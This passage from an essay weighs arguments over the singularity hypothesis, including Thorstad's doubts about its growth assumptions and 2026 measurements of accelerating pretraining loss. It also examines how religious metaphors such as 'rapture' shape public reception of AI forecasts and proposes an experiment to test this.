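In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the idea of machines improving themselves until they far surpass us rests on "undersupported growth assumptions", and that the philosophers who defend it have not overcome the reasons for doubt. His summary of the case does not mention heaven or faith. The dispute goes back to 1998, when Hanson asked whether the difficulty of each improvement grows faster than the improver's intelligence.

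An objection of this kind has a practical advantage over Proudfoot's charge of faith. There will be no explosion if improvement gets hard quickly, and there may be one if it doesn't, whatever forecasters believe about religion or feel about death. People on both sides can also look at the same measurements and change their minds.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI (November 2026) published measurements of how well its models predict text they have not seen, in this case the company's own code. The evaluation group METR (November 2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from these data that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual rules for how models improve with size would have suggested a slowdown.

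Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. So the faster improvement at OpenAI does not seem to be simply the result of faster growth in chip production. Better methods may explain it, and AI may have helped to find them, as someone who expects an intelligence explosion would predict.

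Thorstad's doubts still stand after this evidence, though they are weaker than in 2024. The acceleration had lasted less than a year, and a single good invention could produce a jump of that length without starting a chain. Epoch AI's test of the two models also shows that predicting code well differs from doing research well. But the evidence that would shift the argument is easy to identify. Several more years of acceleration would count against Thorstad, and a return to the old pace would support him.

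OpenAI's post also said that AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of advances in its field as soon as 2027. "Avalanche" is as much a figure of speech as "rapture", and it does not make the forecast more scientific. Readers who are reassured by a metaphor from geology, or alarmed by one from the Bible, are making the same mistake.

### What audiences make of it

Most people cannot check a graph of model errors. Fisher and Severini cite research showing that people without technical training know little about how AI works and depend on metaphors and on what prominent people say. If so, religious language should matter more to a general audience than to specialists, who have other evidence to judge by.

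Religious language has given critics an easy way to dismiss the subject. Eden found in 2016 that some people dismissed worries about AI as cultish, apocalyptic "Rapture of the Nerds" nonsense, and that an American think tank had called Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking fear-mongering Luddites. He thought such attacks made the whole debate look illegitimate and misled the public about how divided the experts were. In these cases, however, the critics introduced the religious language themselves, so a forecaster who avoids words like "transcendence" may still be called a prophet.

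Fisher and Severini report that the apparent mysticism of Kurzweil's view of history led some other forecasters to drop the movement's typical language. They doubt that these writers also dropped the assumptions behind it, and they find traces of a belief that history has a direction even in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a sober and influential book about the dangers of AI. If they are right, removing the religious words can make a forecast harder to judge, because readers are more likely to question "destiny" than a smooth curve based on the same idea.

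Forecasters and their critics also attribute one another's views to nonreligious motives. Fisher and Severini mention that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, partly blamed his worries about AI on being "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen accused some pessimists of wanting regulations that would protect their companies from competition. Such remarks may be true, but they raise the same difficulty as remarks about faith, because people can be right about AI's dangers or how to regulate it whatever their mood or motives.

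The AI researcher Drew McDermott feared that Kurzweil's kind of forecast would harm AI research. His fear was reasonable, because researchers had promised too much before and lost much of their funding when the results did not come. But by 2026 the field had far more money than when Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, and several company heads were using the word "singularity". This does not show that the language helped, since investors had working products to look at.

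Cannon thought religious language had helped make Kurzweil famous, while Bailey feared it would stop people from taking the singularity seriously. They could both be right, because the same book can attract readers who long for transcendence and put off engineers. Fame is also easier to observe than belief, since many people buy a book of prophecies without changing their plans for the future.

An experiment could separate these effects, and psychologists have run some on a fairly close subject. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight experiments with about 2,500 people. Those prompted to think about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations on matters ranging from food to dental treatment. The researchers argued that this happened because thinking about God makes people feel small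 and reminds them that human advisers make mistakes. They also tested whether people trusted AI because it seemed as mysterious as God, and found no support for that.

These experiments do not test whether religious words make a forecast more or less believable, because they concern advice that people could take today and the researchers did not describe the AI as godlike. Researchers could test this by giving people two versions of the same prediction, with the same date and graph. In one, machines "exceed" human intelligence by 2045 and people live much longer. In the other, humanity "transcends" its biology and conquers death. Participants would say how likely they thought the prediction was and how religious they were, since a Mormon transhumanist and an atheist engineer might react in opposite ways. A third version that warns of an apocalypse and promises nothing would also be useful.
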